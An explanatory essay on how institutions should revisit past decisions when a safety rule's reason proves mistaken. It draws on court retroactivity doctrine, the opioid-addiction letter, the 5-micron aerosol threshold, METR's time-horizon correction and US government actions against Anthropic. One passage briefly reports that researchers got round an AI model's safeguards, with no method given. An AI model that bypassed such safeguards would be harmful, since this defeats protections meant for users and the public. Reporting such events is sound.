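# Reviewing Past Decisions After a Safety Rule Turns Out to Rest on a Mistaken Reason

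## Mistaken safety reasons and the choice between looking forward and looking back

A safety rule forbids or permits something to prevent harm. Institutions sometimes apply one for years before finding that they misread the reason for it, or that the reason was never true. Changing the rule for the future is usually easier than deciding what to do about everyone it has already affected. Courts have long argued over that decision, and AI companies and the governments that oversee them now face it too.

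In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, moved its moderators to a new review system and lost an exception to its rule on dangerous organisations. The exception let users discuss a designated person's prison conditions. According to *Öcalan's isolation*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation, nobody at the company noticed the loss for three years, and it was found only because one user appealed.

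On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a new AI model from Anthropic, after Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it shut the model off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

Facebook conceded its error, but whether the June order was an error remains in dispute. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reported for CNN that Anthropic called the reported tricks "simple" and pointed to similar ones for other public models. The Commerce Department lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, but kept the right to reimpose it, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

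### Rule, rationale and action

A rule, the reason for it and a decision made under it can each be wrong independently of the others. Facebook's rule required moderators to remove posts that supported anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The rationale (the reason an institution gave, or relied on, for having the rule) was to prevent real-world harm. The action under the rule was the removal of an Instagram post in February 2021. The Oversight Board found that the lost exception clearly allowed the post and that, even without the exception, removing a call to discuss solitary confinement did nothing to prevent harm.

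The old rule is the one an institution applied before it recognised its mistake, and the corrected rule is the one that replaces it. A past action is any decision made under the old rule, such as a conviction, a ban, an approval or a suspended release.

Government orders can sit on two levels at once. The June letter to Anthropic was an action under existing export regulations. These let the Commerce Department demand a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out. For Anthropic's customers the same letter worked as a rule, and the action was their loss of access. So a reviewer who finds the letter baseless has shown nothing against the regulation behind it. (The regulation's reach is open to a different attack, since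 the department had never before treated access to a model as an export.)

### Four kinds of mistake

When a safety reason was wrong from the start, every past action that relied on it is in doubt, because none ever had the support that officials claimed. In early 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and its risk assessment relied on the claim that the company kept a backdoor into its models after the military had deployed them. By August nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government had backed away from the claim, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some actions may still survive such a mistake. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation without relying on the backdoor claim. Herbert Smith Freehills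 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

Other reasons were right once and became outdated. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it did not believe "today's frontier AI models" were reliable enough, as quoted by Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Suppose that was true in 2026 but a later model is reliable enough. The restriction then loses that reason, but every refusal made in 2026 is still correct. Looking back is useful here only for finding when the reason stopped being true. Actions based on it after that date are as groundless as if it had always been false, and institutions are often slow to notice that the date has passed.

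Facebook's lost exception was a sound rule wrongly applied. The company decided in 2017 that users could discuss detention conditions, but its moderators later removed a post that did so. The argument for looking back is unusually clear here because the removal was wrong by the standard Facebook had already set, so nobody has to judge an old decision by a new one. Looking back is harder in practice, because nobody announces an error like this or lists the people it affected, so someone has to find them.

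Sometimes the stated reason was not the real one. The California court concluded that the government had designated Anthropic to punish it for criticising official views on military AI, and that national security was a pretext. The court found that the government's conduct did not fit a fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, the Secretary of War had proposed invoking a statute that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and immediately afterwards his department was still pursuing a contract with it. The government says it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, regardless of the company's views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting in AI safety dispute*. The Washington court, which ruled two to one under a statute with a broader definition of risk, rejected Anthropic's free-speech argument, and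 Anthropic has challenged that decision.

If a finding of pretext stands, later evidence of danger does little to justify the past action, because danger was not why officials took it. The finding also gives reviewers much more reason than an honest factual error would to examine what else the same officials did on the same stated ground.

People who disagree about an old rule often disagree about which of these mistakes occurred. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who withdrew the controls on Fable 5 citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. On that account, the reason was sound on 12 June but outdated by 30 June, and customers who lost access in between have no complaint about the decision itself. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including much weaker ones,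 could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report. If so, the reason looks wrong from the start, and the customers lost eighteen days of access for very little benefit. Anthropic is an interested party and chose the tests, so its result does not settle the matter.

### Three responses

How far back a correction goes depends partly on whether a past decision is still open. A decision is open until the ordinary time or routes of appeal have run out, and then it becomes final. An institution can apply the corrected rule to future decisions only, extend it to open ones, or reopen final ones as well.

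Applying a correction only to future decisions is called prospective correction, and the best argument for it is that it preserves stability and limits cost. *Retroactive Adjudication*, Beswick's study of how US courts apply new precedents to old disputes, reports that $1.8 billion depended on whether the new ruling applied retroactively in the leading US Supreme Court case on refunds of unconstitutional taxes. In the United Kingdom, the amount at stake was thought to be £55 billion after tax provisions turned out to conflict with European Union law. Safety rules differ from taxes but raise the same problem, because an institution makes many small, inexpensive decisions over the years and would have to cover the cost of undoing them all at once.

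Any correction that applies to past actions is retroactive. The strongest reason to include open decisions is that like cases should be treated alike. Beswick retells a puzzle from the legal scholar Kermit Roosevelt. Two parties do business while settled law favours the first. They fall out, and the first party sues. Before the court gets to their dispute, the Supreme Court decides somebody else's case and changes the rule in a way that favours the second party. If the court now applies the old rule, the second party loses on a point that a stranger has just won, only because the stranger's case came up first. The work of review matters less here than elsewhere, because somebody has to decide the open cases anyway.

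But equal treatment may extend to closed cases, since a person whose appeal ran out last year may have suffered the same wrong as one whose appeal is pending. The third response also adds repair for people who are still in prison, banned or out of pocket. The wrong to them is continuing, and a better rule for other people does not fix it. The Oversight Board reasoned this way about Facebook. Although the company had restored the one post, the Board found that it was failing to respect the right to a remedy, partly because other removals might have gone uncorrected. Reopening a past action means examining it again under the corrected rule, and some reopened decisions will turn out to have been right.

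Beswick argues that courts should stop trying to make new precedents purely prospective. In his view, every precedent is retroactive by nature because a court can only judge past rights from where it stands now, and judges should control the damage by limiting claims. One such limit is laches, a doctrine that restricts relief for people who waited too long to sue. In *Janus* (2018), the Supreme Court held that public-sector unions could not take fees from employees who had not consented. Beswick suggests that a court might let those employees claim back old fees, but only for a period much shorter than the ordinary time limit would allow. An institution can therefore choose separately how far back a correction goes and how much each person gets, and if it cannot provide full repair, it may still be able to provide some. The theory itself is harder to apply outside courts. Beswick confines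 it to them and notes that retroactive legislation raises quite different considerations, and an AI company rewriting its usage policy looks much more like a legislature than a judge.

### Reliance and finality

Two interests weigh against applying a new rule to past decisions. A reliance interest is what a person or body stands to lose because it acted on the old rule, expecting it to hold. The unions in *Janus* had collected fees that were lawful at the time, and some scholars would limit the ruling's retroactive effect because refunds could bankrupt the unions. Third parties can have reliance interests too. After the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage in 2015, some scholars wanted courts to treat couples as married from an earlier date, so that a surviving partner could claim a pension. Others worried about people who had bought property from one member of such a couple, or lent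 that person money, without considering that the law might later treat the two as spouses.

Finality is the interest in leaving final decisions undisturbed, whether or not anyone has acted on them. Few people make plans based on a stranger's conviction, but a legal system in which every conviction stays provisional has to keep evidence, recall witnesses and rehear cases whenever the law changes.

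How much respect people's reliance on a rule deserves depends on whether they could have foreseen the change. Beswick thinks courts hear too much about reliance, because new rulings come out of long public litigation, so even surprising ones are never a complete surprise. This is a fair point about courts, but it is weaker when an institution keeps a rule's workings to itself, as Facebook did with its exceptions, because outsiders then cannot see the mistake or guess that a correction is coming.

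### Too strict and too lax

Who gains from looking back depends on whether the old rule was too strict or too lax. If it forbade something it should have allowed, correcting past decisions gives something back to the people it restrained, with the risk that some of them were rightly restrained on other grounds. If it allowed something it should have forbidden, correcting past decisions takes something away from people who followed the rule, but leaving those decisions alone may let the harm continue. US sales tax is an example of the second case, though not one about safety. For half a century, businesses with no physical presence in a state were exempt from its sales tax. When the Supreme Court reconsidered the exemption, online sellers warned that they could face back taxes in hundreds or even thousands of jurisdictions.

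A safety rule can be sound even if it blocks some harmless things. Anthropic's models have classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the June order, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more ordinary coding work. Blocking any one harmless request is an error, but Anthropic accepted these errors to miss fewer harmful requests. The rule is too strict in the sense that matters here only if the reason for accepting these errors is mistaken, for instance because the behaviour it blocks was never dangerous.

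AI decisions differ in how much a later correction can undo. An account ban lasts until someone lifts it, so a correction can still restore access years later. A blocked request is over in seconds, and its user has long since gone elsewhere. But past blocks can remain in the training data for automated moderation, which is why the Oversight Board told Facebook to remove its old errors from that data where necessary. With model releases and the safety assessments behind them, the problem is that the original decision may have been too lax. A company that finds a fault in its tests can switch off a model it hosts, to the detriment of everyone who has built on it, but it cannot recall a model whose files others have already downloaded.

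Government orders vary the most. The two orders against Anthropic immediately affected customers and contractors. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls from the Biden administration, had "never been enforced" when the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). There is therefore no past enforcement to reopen, although a company that changed its plans in expectation of the rule may still have lost money.

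## Finding out what was wrong with the reason and whether the rule survives it

A rule can outlive the reason that people gave for it. Before an institution decides what to do about past actions, it has to work out what the mistake was and how much depended on it. Five questions do most of this work, in this order:

1. What reason did the institution give for the rule?
2. What source did that reason rest on?
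3. What did the people behind the source actually find?
4. Would the institution have adopted the rule without the mistake?
5. Does another reason support the rule now?

The stated reason comes first even where reviewers suspect a pretext, as a California court found in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, because nobody can show that officials hid their motive without first pinning down the one they gave. Institutions tend to skip the second and third questions, since a claim that everyone repeats hardly seems to need checking. (Judges do this too: in *Jogee* in 2016, the UK Supreme Court found that courts had followed a misreading of older cases on accomplices for more than thirty years.)

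The last two questions are easily confused, but they bear on different decisions. If the institution would have adopted the rule anyway, the mistake made no difference to the people affected, and their cases need no correction because of it. Whether another reason supports the rule now matters only for deciding whether to keep it. If later evidence supports a rule that the institution would never have adopted without its mistake, the institution should keep the rule, but it is still accountable to the people it restrained before anyone had that evidence.

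### A five-sentence letter

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had reviewed the files of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, one of them major, among patients with no history of addiction. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

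Porter and Jick wrote only five sentences. They gave no doses, length of treatment, definition of addiction or length of follow-up. They also didn't report how many of the 11,882 patients had no history of addiction, so dividing the four reported cases by that total to get one in 3,000 does not strictly give the addiction rate for that group.

By the 1990s doctors faced a different decision, whether to prescribe strong opioids for chronic pain to people living at home. A professional norm developed that they could do so with little fear of addiction. It was less formal than a written rule, but it had a stated reason (addiction is rare) and an often-cited source.

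*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) tracked every citation of the letter up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each article portrayed it. The letter had been cited 608 times, compared with a median of 11 for other letters from the same few issues of the journal. Of the citing articles, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that people who take opioids as patients seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin entered the market, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. One citing author, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

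The 80.8% may include papers that left out the hospital setting while criticising the letter, so it is not a count of false statements. But the omission caused the harm, because it kept readers from seeing that the evidence concerned different patients. The misreading also persisted. *The opioid epidemic*, a 2017 review, described the four cases as occurring after the patients had left hospital, although the letter reported no follow-up.

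It is unclear whether the norm would have spread without the letter. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing prescribers' fears, but a citation count cannot show how many doctors would otherwise have prescribed less. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence*, searched an archive of documents from opioid lawsuits and found 3,666 that cited one or more of 15 articles in support of five inaccurate claims. The letter is only one of five articles they list for the claim that prescribed opioids are rarely addictive. Not all of the misreading was innocent. In 2007, OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about addiction.

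So the norm might well have spread anyway, but that doesn't justify it, because the other reasons for it were often weak too. One of them was "pseudoaddiction", the idea that a patient who seems addicted may really need more pain relief. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea and none that had tested it empirically. A reviewer who removes one misread source therefore has to read the other sources too.

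Part of the norm survives. Severe pain is still a good reason to give hospital patients opioids for a short time. Porter and Jick's figures provide modest support for this, but none for long-term prescriptions at home.

### The 5-micron line

Health agencies, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, long divided what people breathe out into "droplets", which fall within a metre or two, and "aerosols", which float. They drew the line at a diameter of 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Anyone could look up Porter and Jick's letter, but the 5-micron figure was not in the work that people credited for it for decades. The line mattered in early 2020, when the WHO held that COVID-19 spread by droplets and recommended close-fitting N95 respirators for health workers only during certain procedures, such as intubation.

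In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) traced the citations for the 5-micron threshold back from the agencies' guidance. Often there was no source. Where there was one, the citations often led to William Wells, who studied the spread of tuberculosis in the 1930s. But Wells's 1934 papers set a boundary of 100 microns between droplets that reach the ground before they evaporate and droplets that evaporate first. They do not contain a 5-micron threshold. A 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall from head height in still air.

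The smaller number seems to come from research on workplace air, which suggested that only particles of 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lungs. On this account, later writers took a number that was sound for where particles settle in the body and used it for how long they stay in the air. Randall and colleagues found no document that makes this switch explicitly, so this part is a reconstruction. The mismatch with Wells is much more certain, because anyone can check it.

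Researchers still disagree about what should replace the old size cutoff. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* puts the correct cutoff at 60 to 100 microns, depending on conditions, so the old figure was off by a factor of more than a thousand in droplet mass. Randall and colleagues doubt that any fixed size will work, because breath leaves the mouth as a turbulent cloud that carries droplets of all sizes.

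Keeping a metre or two away from other people is still sensible despite the mistaken reasoning behind the rule, because infection is more common at close range whichever way the virus travels. Randall and colleagues accept that observation and reject only the explanation for it. The limit on respirators has no such support, because it depended on the virus not floating in the air. A shortage could have justified a different rule, rationing respirators, which would have ended with the shortage and would not have required telling health workers that they were safe without one.

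### When a US agency's reason fails

Under the settled *Chenery* rule, US courts uphold a government agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission said it was applying principles that judges had already established about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not extend that far, and it would not uphold the order on any other ground.

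After the managers won, the Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its own reading of the statute and its experience of reorganisations. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. Under *Chenery*, an agency can therefore keep a rule whose reason has failed, but it must reconsider the rule and give a better reason itself.

An agency that gave several reasons at the start can avoid this, because courts will uphold its action on one sound reason if it would clearly have acted on that reason alone. This test is a legal version of the fourth diagnostic question. The Federal Communications Commission had dropped a rule requiring broadcasters to air contrasting views, partly because it thought the rule unconstitutional and partly because it thought the rule bad policy. In *Syracuse Peace Council v. FCC* (1989), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld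 the decision on policy grounds without ruling on the constitutional argument.

A court that finds the reasons inadequate must also decide what happens while the agency thinks again. The usual remedy is to vacate the rule, which means cancelling it. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the same appeals court explained when it would leave a flawed rule in place instead. The Commission charged its licensees fees but exempted non-profit educational institutions, partly because they could not easily pass the cost on. It had not properly explained why a uranium processor with a similar complaint had to pay. The court weighed two factors:

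- how serious the rule's deficiencies are, and so how much doubt there is that the agency chose correctly
- how disruptive an interim change would be, given that the agency may later change the rule again

It left the fees in place because the Commission might well find an adequate explanation and because refunds could have cost the Commission money it could never collect again.

With safety rules, the second factor can keep even a seriously flawed rule in force. In July 2008 the same court found fundamental flaws in the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited power-plant pollution that drifts across state lines, and vacated it. In December the court decided to leave the rule in place while the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a new one, because cancelling it would have removed the protection in the meantime. The rule stayed in force until the end of 2014. Critics of this remedy say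 that an agency with a working rule has little reason to hurry, although in this case lawsuits against the replacement caused much of the delay.

The *Allied-Signal* test also seems lopsided when the old rule was too strict. Its second factor covers the disruption of dropping a rule but has no obvious place for the harm that keeping it does to the people it wrongly restrains. A company or regulator that borrows the test should count both.

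### Whether a new reason may come later

The case for letting an institution supply a new reason afterwards is that the public cares much more about whether a rule is right than about whether its authors first explained it well. If the rule prevents harm, cancelling it over a bad explanation hurts the people it protects rather than the institution that explained it badly. And if the institution will adopt the same rule again anyway, as the Commission did after *Chenery*, making it start over can look like a wasteful formality.

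But people who need a justification usually find one, and they look much less carefully for reasons they were wrong. A reason found later did not influence the decision, so it isn't evidence that anyone weighed the costs properly at the time. The people affected also had no chance to answer it.

The Supreme Court divided over whether a department can defend a decision with reasons it gives later in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended a programme that protected from deportation immigrants who were brought to the country as children. Its acting head gave a brief legal reason in 2017, and her successor added policy reasons nine months later. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, refused to consider the added reasons unless the department made a fresh decision, because otherwise litigants and courts would have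 to keep responding to new justifications. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the rule against late reasons should stop lawyers from inventing them in court, but should not exclude an official explanation from the head of the department.

The majority has the stronger argument about past actions, and the objection is much weaker for future ones. A new reason can support a rule from the day the institution adopts it openly and lets people challenge it. It should not be used to justify earlier decisions unless the institution can show, from what it knew and recorded at the time, that it would have acted on that reason anyway. *Chenery* does not bind private companies, so an AI company can keep changing the reason it gives a user for a ban. That is a good argument for the company to adopt the same discipline voluntarily.

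### Tracing the decisions that depended on the mistake

Once an institution knows what was wrong, it has to find out which past actions the mistake affected. With measurements this can be quick. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a "50% time horizon" for each model: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which it predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It has each model attempt about 230 tasks, several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

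p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the results. But until 3 March 2026, its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve slightly too flat, as METR (2026) explained later that month. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so few results show where it starts to fail, and a flatter curve falls to 50% only at longer tasks. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. It also generally lowered the 80% horizons, the task lengths at which METR predicts an 80% success rate, because a flatter curve drops below 80% sooner.

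METR then recomputed the values for all models. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, though their 80% horizons changed more. The new value for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its chart eleven days before the fix, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

This was easy because METR had kept the result of every attempt and only had to fit the curves again, and because no one was entitled to have the old number kept. METR's analysis code and raw data are public, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so outsiders can repeat the work.

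Decisions based on the number are harder to revisit. Suppose a developer delays the release of any model with a 50% horizon above ten hours. If a correction lowers one model's horizon from 11 hours to 9, its delay depended on the mistake, but a model corrected from 15 hours to 12 would have been delayed anyway. A committee that considered the figure alongside a dozen other test results cannot rerun its vote with one number changed, because its members have learned too much since then and may not know what they would have done. Meanwhile, a rival may have released its own model and taken the developer's customers.

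Reviewers also need to know which figure each decision used. METR's mistake would have made a limit based on 50% horizons too strict for strong models, and one based on 80% horizons too lax. Recomputing the measure does not help people who misunderstood it. One of its main authors warned in a January post for METR (2026) that the time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. A decision that relied on that misreading has the same fault as the citations of Porter and Jick, whichever figure it used.

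The size of the error matters too. METR's confidence intervals often extend to double the estimate or half of it, and leaving out publicly available tasks would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, according to METR's announcement of the new version, although nobody had made a mistake. Any decision that a 20% error could change was already fragile before METR found the error.

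Most institutions lack data like METR's and have to work from documents. Reviewers can start by searching for the faulty source, but they should also search for the claim itself, because citations do not reliably show which decisions relied on it. Gupta and colleagues found that opioid companies listed Porter and Jick's letter among the references in applications to the US drug regulator without ever discussing it, and such a list does not show whether an official relied on the letter. An official may also have relied on the claim without citing a source, because a claim that has become common knowledge no longer needs one. Reviewers should also follow the claim into training courses and guidelines that others then relied on.

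Some records will show that the faulty reason was the only one, so those decisions clearly depended on it. Others will show a separate reason that the institution would have acted on anyway. Many will probably show neither. It seems fairest to assume that these decisions depended on the faulty reason until the institution shows otherwise, since it chose what to write down, and a person it banned or refused cannot prove what an official was thinking. The institution will then have to re-examine some decisions that were right all along. An AI company can keep their number small by recording, with each decision, the figure it used, the version of the test and the threshold it applied.

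## How courts decide how far back a correction reaches

Once an institution has traced which past actions depended on its mistake, it has to decide how many of them to correct. Courts face the same decision whenever they overrule an earlier case, and the US Supreme Court has changed its approach several times since 1965. Most of the legal systems described here apply a correction to cases that are still open. They disagree much more about whether to apply it to final cases, and whether a court may ever protect people who followed the old rule.

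### Whether judges find the law or make it

According to William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, judges have no power to make new law and only "maintain and expound the old one". On this view, known as the declaratory theory, an overruled decision was always a mistaken account of the law, and every correction is retroactive because the corrected rule was in force all along.

The legal philosopher John Austin called it a "childish fiction" that judges don't make law, since they plainly do. But people who followed the old rule have a complaint that doesn't depend on whether he was right. Someone who paid a tax in 1990 could only consult the decisions courts had made by then, and it does little good to tell her now that the law was really different. If judges made the old rule, it was real law while it lasted, and a court can leave in place what people did under it.

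In *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst Oil* (1932), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution lets state courts choose whether a new rule applies to past events or only to future ones. The justices allowed Montana's highest court to announce a new rule for future cases while applying the old one to the parties in front of it. According to Shannon's *The Retroactive and Prospective Application of Judicial Decisions*, many state courts have continued to limit some of their rulings to the future.

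Beswick thinks the debate over whether judges find or make law cannot settle how far back a ruling reaches, because people on each side disagree among themselves about retroactivity. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that judges make law, but he thought they should do it "as though they were 'finding' it", which for him excluded rulings that apply only to the future. Lon Fuller, who defended a version of natural law, would have allowed such rulings in exceptional cases.

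A more modest part of the declaratory theory still holds. A court resolving a dispute about past events has to apply some view of the law to them, and it needs a good reason to apply a view it has just rejected. The US Supreme Court spent about thirty years trying to find such a reason.

### Balancing in the United States

In 1958 police in Louisiana searched Victor Linkletter's home and business without a warrant, and a court convicted him of burglary. His conviction became final in 1960. A year later, in *Mapp v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court barred state courts from using illegally obtained evidence, and Linkletter asked for his release.

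In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a correction does not always have to be retroactive. The Court weighed the purpose of the new rule, how far states had relied on the old one, and how retroactive correction would affect the justice system. The new rule excluded illegally seized evidence to deter police from illegal searches, and releasing prisoners could not deter searches that had already happened. The illegality also did not make the evidence less reliable. Linkletter lost, even though police had searched his home a year after they searched the home of Dollree Mapp, whose case established the rule.

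This approach let the Court give each new rule its own starting date. The Court applied *Miranda*, which requires police to warn suspects of their right to silence, only to trials that began after that ruling. From 1967 it also denied the benefit of some new rules to defendants whose appeals were still open, while granting it to the defendant whose case had produced the rule. Lawyers call this selective prospectivity. Under pure prospectivity, a new rule does not apply to past events, even in the case that produced it.

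The Court extended balancing to civil cases in *Chevron Oil v. Huson* (1971). Gaines Huson was injured on an offshore drilling rig in 1965 and sued a little over two years later. Lower courts then thought that federal maritime law governed such accidents and set no fixed time limit. While his case was pending, the Supreme Court held in another case that state law applied, and Louisiana gave injured people only one year to sue. The Court let Huson continue after considering three factors:

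- whether the ruling sets a new principle, by overruling clear precedent or by deciding a question whose answer was not clearly foreshadowed
- whether applying the ruling to the past would help or hinder its purpose
- how much injustice or hardship that would cause

The *Chevron Oil* factors are the obvious model for an institution that wants to weigh each correction on its merits, and they led to a humane result in Huson's case. But they require a court to predict hardship across thousands of cases it has not seen. Beswick points out that they also leave open whose reliance counts. In later cases, judges considered the reliance of state treasuries, officials and even the legislators who had passed an unconstitutional law.

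### A fixed rule for open cases

The way courts treated defendants with open appeals became the hardest part to defend. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court made it easier to prove that a prosecutor had removed jurors because of their race. Randall Griffith, a Black defendant from the same county as James Batson, had made much the same complaint, and his case was still open when Batson won.

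*Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987) gave Griffith the benefit of the new rule and ended selective prospectivity in criminal appeals. The Court reasoned that judges decide cases rather than legislate, so they should apply their best understanding of the law to every case properly before them. It also considered it unfair to let one defendant benefit from a new rule while others in the same position do not. *Griffith* makes no exception for rulings that break sharply with the past, because the unfairness is the same however surprising the ruling is.

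Civil cases took longer. In May 1983, truckers sued to stop an Arkansas road tax due to take effect in July. While their appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled for other truckers in *Scheiner*, a similar challenge to a Pennsylvania tax. In *American Trucking Associations v. Smith* (1990), the Court denied the Arkansas truckers full refunds for what they had paid before *Scheiner*, and four justices explained that the state had relied on older law in good faith. Justice Stevens wrote in dissent, "They should not lose simply because we decided *Scheiner* first." The truckers had done everything they could to warn Arkansas, so after May 1983 the state was relying on winning the lawsuit.

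Three years later, in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), a majority of the Supreme Court adopted much the same view. Virginia had taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of its own retired employees. After the Supreme Court struck down a similar tax in Michigan, Virginia's courts used the *Chevron Oil* factors to refuse refunds for earlier years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that when it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, every court must apply that rule in all open cases, whether the events happened before or after the ruling.

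*Harper* left Virginia some choice about how to remedy the inequality, so it did not guarantee the retirees a full refund. Shannon notes that it also did not expressly forbid pure prospectivity. But pure prospectivity is unattractive because few people will pay for years of litigation that can only help others.

### Final convictions

An all-white jury in Illinois convicted Frank Teague, a Black man, and his complaint was similar to Griffith's. But his conviction became final before *Batson*, so he had to challenge it through habeas corpus, in which a prisoner asks a court to decide whether his detention is lawful. Habeas corpus is a form of collateral review, which is separate from the direct review of an ordinary appeal.

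*Teague v. Lane* (1989) replaced the *Linkletter* balancing test with a presumption against reopening final convictions under new rules. According to the leading opinion, federal courts review state convictions mainly to make state courts follow the Constitution as it stands at the time. Reopening a conviction after a state court correctly applied the law of its day would not serve that purpose, and would punish the court for failing to predict the new rule. The opinion made exceptions for rules about what conduct the law may punish and for "watershed" rules of procedure that are essential to a fair trial.

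A rule is "new" for this purpose unless earlier decisions dictated it. So *Teague* does not stop a prisoner from relying on a rule that was settled when his conviction became final, although a 1996 statute adds other obstacles. The distinction also makes sense for mistakes outside court, because an institution that broke its own settled rule cannot claim that it had no way of knowing better.

The watershed exception lasted until 2021, when the Supreme Court ended it in *Edwards v. Vannoy*. Louisiana had allowed juries to convict by votes of 10 to 2, but in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) the Court held that verdicts in serious cases must be unanimous. Thedrick Edwards was serving life for armed robbery, kidnapping and rape after non-unanimous verdicts, and his conviction had been final since 2011. The majority, in an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh, refused to apply *Ramos* to him.

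Kavanaugh argued that the Court could hardly make the unanimity rule retroactive when in 1968 it had refused to do so for the right to a jury trial itself. He also warned that witnesses die or forget, that some guilty people would go free, and that Edwards's victims would have to testify again fifteen years after the crimes. No new procedural rule had qualified as watershed in the 32 years since *Teague*, so he called the exception "theoretical, not real," and the Court abolished it. Louisiana and Oregon, which had both allowed split verdicts, were left to decide what to do about their old convictions.

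Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two others, objected that nobody had asked the Court to abolish the exception. She wrote that the Court had done so "with barely a reason given", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Requirement for jury unanimity in serious cases isn't retroactive, Supreme Court rules*. Kavanaugh replied that Kagan had voted against the unanimity rule in *Ramos*, and that defendants as a group were better off with his two votes than with hers.

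The serious argument behind this reply is that if every correction reopened every old case, judges would be much more reluctant to admit mistakes, and future defendants would suffer. The main opinion in *Ramos* had reassured the two states that the ruling would probably not apply to final convictions. But this argument places the burden of everyone else's better rule on people already in prison, who get nothing in return. It is also a weak reason to abolish the exception altogether, because an exception that almost never applies is unlikely to discourage judges from making many corrections.

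Ho (2021), in *Finality, Comity, and Retroactivity in Criminal Procedure*, argues that the Supreme Court gives too much weight to finality and to respect for state courts. He would apply new constitutional rules to all final convictions when a state court reviews a state conviction or a federal court reviews a federal one. His case is strongest for federal convictions, because reviewing them doesn't interfere with any state. State courts can already apply new rules to more final convictions than *Teague* requires, as the Court confirmed in *Danforth v. Minnesota* (2008).

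Courts that treat open and final cases differently also need a rule for final cases that reopen for some other reason. Arizona's highest court upheld James McKinney's death sentence in 1996, and six years later the US Supreme Court held that a jury must find the facts that make a defendant eligible for the death penalty. In 2015 a federal court ruled that Arizona had wrongly disregarded McKinney's post-traumatic stress disorder. The state court then reweighed the evidence itself and upheld the sentence again. McKinney argued that this had put his case back on direct review, which would entitle him to a jury. In 2020 five justices disagreed, because Arizona classed the reweighing as collateral review. Ho observes that McKinney would have had a jury if the state had called the same step a resentencing. Any institution that treats open and final decisions differently should therefore decide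 in advance whether a partly reopened decision counts as open, because otherwise the answer will depend on whoever labels the reopening.

### When the conduct was never a crime

The remaining *Teague* exception covers what US courts call substantive rules, which change what conduct the law punishes or which people it can punish in a given way. Procedural rules change only how a court decides whether someone is guilty or what sentence to impose. A person convicted under a faulty procedure may well be guilty, and a new trial might end the same way, but no trial could properly have convicted someone whose conduct was never a crime.

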